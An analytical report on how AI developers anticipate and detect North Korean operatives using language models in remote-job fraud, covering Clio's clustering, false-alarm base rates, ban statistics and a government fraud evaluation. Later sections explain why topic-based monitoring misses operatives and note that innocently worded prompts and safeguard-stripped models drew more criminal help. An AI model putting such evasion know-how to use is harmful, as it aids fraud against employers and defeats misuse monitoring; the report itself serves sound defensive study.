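Developers have a good argument for concentrating on a few risks. Anthropic says that extra attention to a small number is more likely to produce robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that those safeguards often help with other risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Both companies have other staff working on lesser harms. A pandemic cannot be undone, but an employer who loses several months' wages and pays a legal bill because of a fraud can still dismiss the operative and change the passwords.

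These tests can also have serious consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has such abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If testers had missed these abilities because they were measuring help with job applications, the mistake could have done far more harm than the entire employment fraud.

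A proper test of uplift for the fraud would also be expensive. An assessor would need programmers to do a realistic remote job, some with the model and some without. At the $120,000 salary in the Florida case, 40 programmers would cost about $370,000 for four weeks, not including the cost of designing the tasks and marking the work. A large AI developer can afford that, but the time is a bigger problem. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

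The result also probably wouldn't have changed a release decision. Suppose OpenAI had found in 2024 that GPT-4o let operatives hold 40% more jobs. The model would have helped them by writing good letters and working code, which is what honest customers pay for. OpenAI could not have removed those abilities without losing most of the product's value. If it had held the model back, operatives could have used a competitor's. Google explicitly considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, and for this fraud, other models could usually do much the same.

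A finding can be useful even if it does not stop a release. If OpenAI had described the fraud in advance, its investigators would have known what combination of requests to look for, and it could have contacted the agencies that were already following the operatives. A few days with the American guidance of May 2022 and an early copy of the model might have been enough to write that description, without a four-week experiment. Scarce resources are therefore a convincing reason to leave the fraud out of the expensive tests, but a much weaker reason not to write a short threat model.

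The defence is also right that one missed case does not prove a biased method. Suppose there are 50 ways to make serious money by misusing a language model, and assessors anticipate 45 of them. The other five will produce surprising news reports, and someone who reads only those reports will think the assessors are incompetent. Showing bias would require knowing what they got right and whether their misses have something in common.

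GPT-3's medical spam and the North Korean fraud are both ordinary ways of making money that became easier with better text. Two examples are very few, but Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a slightly broader comparison. It grouped the company's most notable misuse cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Only biological misuse clearly matches one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy.

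The policy is meant for rare and terrible events, which will hardly ever appear in a misuse report if its safeguards work or if the events are as unlikely as everyone hopes. Their absence from such reports therefore does not show that the policy is flawed. The mismatch does suggest that catastrophic-risk frameworks are a poor guide to what users will actually do, so a developer needs another method for anticipating common misuse.

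### Choosing scenarios differently

Some proposals would make the existing approach more systematic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including the intent behind the harm, the AI's competence and how far the harm reaches. It then traces each risk step by step from the initial hazard to the resulting damage. This tracing would suit the employment fraud, because an assessor could see what the operative needs at each step and who else could supply it. But the paper applies the method to six commonly discussed catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so an assessor who starts from that list will understand those six better without identifying new ones.

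An assessor could also start from criminal businesses that already make money, by collecting recent warnings from police, sanctions authorities and banks and picking the schemes with the largest revenues. For each scheme, they would list the steps, find out which are slow or expensive, and ask whether a model could do those more cheaply. The best comparison is with what the criminals pay now, so the assessor would need prices for hired help such as translators, stand-ins and freelance programmers. Anthropic already judges uplift in hacking by speed, scale and depth, and speed and scale would apply to most frauds with little change.

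For the North Korean scheme, this would have led fairly directly to the right questions. An assessor could have taken the writing tasks from the 2022 guidance and tried them with GPT-4 in an afternoon. But this example makes the method look better than it is, because we already know which warning to choose. In 2022 the same assessor would also have had warnings about romance scams, fake invoices, tax fraud and many other schemes, and might have tested one of those instead.

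Researchers could test the method without hindsight by listing 20 criminal schemes that governments had warned about by mid-2022 and asking people who have not followed the subject since to choose the five that language models would help most. They could then compare those choices with the misuse that AI developers later reported. If five of the 20 schemes turned out to involve heavy use of AI, random choices would get 1.25 right on average. A method that regularly found three or four would be worth using. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, so the case for starting from known crimes rests on its plausibility and on one example chosen after the event.

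Developers could also make more use of what their own investigators find. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its detection work had changed in response to real misuse, and its governance framework lists monitoring after release as one source for assessing risk. Yet its system card for o3 and o4-mini, published two months after its first report on the fraud, included no test for it. It might help if, whenever investigators published a new kind of misuse, the developer had to state in its next system card whether the new model makes that misuse easier, or explain why nobody checked.

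Tests for catastrophes would still be needed alongside these methods. Police have no records of a biological weapon that only a future model could help design, and OpenAI points out that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. A list of known crimes is useful for a different purpose, and it would be cheap to maintain because governments write most of it and publish it for free.

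## How such misuse is found after release

Anthropic found the operatives' accounts largely with outside help, first from public reporting and then from private exchanges with other investigators. According to its August 2025 report, the company has since improved its tools for collecting "indicators", such as internet addresses and domain names already linked to an attacker, and for matching them with activity on its service.

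This kind of search is more likely to find operatives whom somebody has already noticed. Anthropic would have had much more trouble finding a team that no employer, journalist or security firm had exposed, however often its members used Claude. Anthropic's figures on how operatives use Claude therefore describe people with some known connection to the fraud, and teams that stayed hidden may have used it differently.

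### Two other discoveries

The same report describes two other cases that Anthropic found by itself. On 22 October 2024, people behind Contagious Interview, the North Korean campaign of fake recruiters, opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them immediately, and the users abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The users had connected through addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had linked to North Korea. Since there were no prompts, the checks must have relied entirely on information about the accounts.

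Anthropic presents this as a success, and it took little effort. But the checks caught only half the accounts, and the rest went unused because the users gave up. The campaign also continued without Claude. Its operators developed new malware and, according to outside research that Anthropic cites, compromised more than 140 victims.

In the second case, a Russian-speaking developer was using Claude to write malware disguised as ordinary applications such as Zoom. Anthropic found the developer with Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic. Few honest customers ask for programs that hide from security software, so the topic suggested misuse in a way that a request to fix a broken web form would not. Even so, samples of the malware appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code.

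### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, a tool described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), lets Anthropic's staff look for patterns in conversations without reading millions of them. A language model first records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details. Clio turns each topic description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups similar conversations into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

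In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio's grouping recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a small cluster could reveal who was in it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information might leak from Clio despite such protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Anthropic drops this minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations. With the minimum in place, a team of eight operatives might not appear in the results. In these investigations, a small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

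Clio has been good at finding coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexual role-play.

Parts of the employment fraud might leave a similar pattern. The team that McKenzie joined used a standard prompt to generate work histories for its personas. If members had sent it from several accounts, Clio might well have grouped the conversations, and someone reading the summary might have wondered why so many people were asking for the same invented work history.

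The daily programming is much harder to pick out. An operative's question about a settings page would be grouped with other questions about web and mobile applications, a category that made up more than 10% of the million Claude conversations that Tamkin and colleagues examined. Clio groups conversations by topic, and an operative would ask about the same topics as an honest programmer doing the same job. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what a user intends and can miss misuse spread across several companies' models. It also does not support analysis by geography, so it would not show that a group of users who claimed to be in California was working from Shenyang.

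Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other automatic checks, which often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and job applications. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in these documents triggered the flags. The checks wrongly flagged some programming questions about security and networks too. Correcting these errors is plainly right for honest users, but it may make the checks less likely to flag an operative who asks for the same help.

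Looser checks instead miss real misuse. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examines romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds an online relationship with someone before taking their money. Popular safety filters detected 0.0% of the scam dialogues. An affectionate message, like an operative's web page, usually contains nothing that a filter could reasonably flag.

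### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Even a detector that could recognise operatives from their requests would raise many false alarms, because operatives are rare. In an invented example, 10 million people use a model for programming, 1,000 of them are operatives, and the detector is right 99% of the time about both groups. It flags 990 operatives, but also 1% of the 9,999,000 honest users, or 99,990 people, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

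At ten minutes per account, checking all the alarms would take about 16,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight people. For even half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest programmer in 10,000. Even 99% accuracy is an optimistic assumption, because the two groups send such similar requests.

Information about the account can be much more selective. Suppose that half the operatives have some link to a known operative, such as a shared connection, a persona that an employer has reported or an outside tip, and that only one honest user in 10,000 has such a link by accident. If these accidents have nothing to do with what people ask, the same invented population gives these results:

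| What raises the alarm | Operatives flagged | Honest users flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the requests | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Link to a known operative | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Both together | 495 | 10 | 98% |

The text of users' requests becomes useful once the link has narrowed the search. An investigator can learn a lot from it when starting with 1,500 suspicious accounts, but very little when starting with 10 million. However, the combined method misses all the operatives with no known link and a few others, who together make up just over half the total.

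Operatives' own use of AI can also provide the links. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that operatives' use of AI at every step had "increased their exposure", because OpenAI could share what it learned with other companies and the authorities. They may then find accounts, applications or laptop farms that OpenAI cannot see, and send OpenAI new leads.

### Bans of honest users

False alarms are a practical concern because developers do ban people by mistake. The table uses Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), along with Anthropic's later figures for the first half of 2026. The last column is calculated from these sources.

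| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The periods may not be fully comparable because Anthropic's 2026 description of the bans also covers its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude, while the earlier descriptions mention only the usage policy. The totals do not show how many banned users were operatives. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. If it had banned everyone the hypothetical text detector flagged, it would have wrongly banned more than twice that many people to catch 990 operatives.

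Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. The automatic bans of October 2024 were easier to justify because few honest customers would connect through addresses that investigators had already tied to North Korean hackers.

### What developers cannot see or stop

None of these methods works on a model that an operative has downloaded and runs privately. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that attackers would be running their own models within a year and that the view of their activity that OpenAI's reports offer would be lost.

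In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had installed several programs for running language models on its own machines. Genians learned this from months of work on a server that the group used for attacks, where it also found saved tutorials in Korean. It judged that Kimsuky was still learning how to use AI in its operations. The group had also collected software for connecting to commercial models, so it had not given them up.

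Kimsuky steals information rather than earning programmers' wages, so its methods may not carry over to the employment fraud. Investigators who got inside operatives' teams mostly saw them using ChatGPT, which is easier to use than a privately installed model. But operatives would lose little by switching to a model they can download and run themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Operatives were already building web pages with the models of early 2025, so a lag of a few months would hardly matter for that work.

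Bans have not stopped the fraudsters from using commercial services either. OpenAI banned accounts in early 2025, but the newcomer McKenzie followed in 2026 still used ChatGPT to prepare her persona. Microsoft's October 2026 findings on North Korean groups also suggest this.

Bans may still make the fraud more expensive. Facilitators help operatives buy access to AI models, which suggests that getting and keeping accounts takes some effort. It would be useful to know how long a banned team takes to resume work and what it pays for new accounts, but none of the developers has published such figures.

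### Which cases reach the public

Developers publish only a small selection of what they find. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Choosing the most notable and novel cases makes sense for warnings, because other companies need to hear about new methods more than they need more examples of old ones.

Reports of selected misuse cases are a poor way to learn how common any misuse is, because a fraud can drop out of them when it becomes routine. Anthropic also says that none of its 2026 misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. That is interesting for hacking, but it is little evidence of whether operatives use those models for ordinary programming, which would be unlikely to be selected for a report.

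If Anthropic published even a rough count of the accounts it bans for each kind of misuse, readers could see whether employment fraud was growing. The count would not have to include details that operatives could use.

### What incident databases add

Public databases of AI incidents get much of their material from the same developers, so they are less neutral than they might seem. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the operatives' use of Claude, *Incident 1201*, links to Anthropic's August 2025 report and two news articles. The entry also combines the employment fraud with an extortion campaign and the sale of ransomware.

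The entry is dated 27 August 2025, around the time Anthropic published its report, although the fraud had been running for years. Software classified it under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which fits the extortion better than the salary fraud. The fraud involved many accounts and probably many employers, but it counts as one incident, and people searching by category for employment fraud might miss it.

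Automatic collection can introduce further errors. *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that the OECD builds from news coverage. Its AI-generated summary describes Kimsuky as having deployed AI tools to automate attacks, whereas Genians thought the group was still building up its abilities. The databases are useful for finding sources and noticing kinds of misuse one had not considered, but much less useful for measuring how common a misuse is or how far it has advanced.

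### Government work on criminal misuse

Governments can draw on police records and investigators that AI developers lack. When the UK government gave the AI Security Institute its current name, it announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the approach, in which researchers identify the stages of a crime where AI could help most, test models on those stages, and have experts on serious crime play the criminal.

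The institute also searches anonymised, publicly available records of how people use AI for signs of misuse, which do not depend on what developers choose to publish. But public collections can differ considerably from a company's own traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found that one contained unusually many requests for image prompts and another had more conversations testing what models could do. North Korean operatives may rarely appear in either collection.

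Researchers at the institute, Mai, Gausen and colleagues, also tested models on fraud in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). They worked with police and policy officials to write sequences of twelve prompts that follow a crime from planning to expansion. They mention remote jobs under false identities among the reported uses of AI, but tested romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They chose these crimes for how common and harmful they are, based partly on British figures, such as the £106 million a year that romance fraud costs victims in the UK. A fraud that mostly targets American employers would not stand out in such figures.

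Researchers scored 20,088 responses from fourteen models on a six-point scale for how directly a criminal could use them. About 88.5% scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Making the requests sound innocent raised the average score by 0.86 points. Models altered to remove their safeguards were the most helpful, and 22.5% of their responses contained ready-to-use material, compared with 5.6% overall.

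Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current models provide is of fairly little help with fraud unless the user tries hard to get around the safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring about the three crimes they tested, but not about the employment fraud. Even their innocently worded prompts concealed a request for help with a crime, for instance by presenting it as research for a security presentation. An operative who asks a model to fix a broken web page has nothing to conceal from it, and gets finished work rather than information about fraud. To cover this case, the institute would have to score whether an employer would accept the code.

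Mai and colleagues also note that incident reports rarely include which AI models criminals used or how well existing defences worked. Developers could supply much of this information, since they know which model each banned account used and which check caught it.
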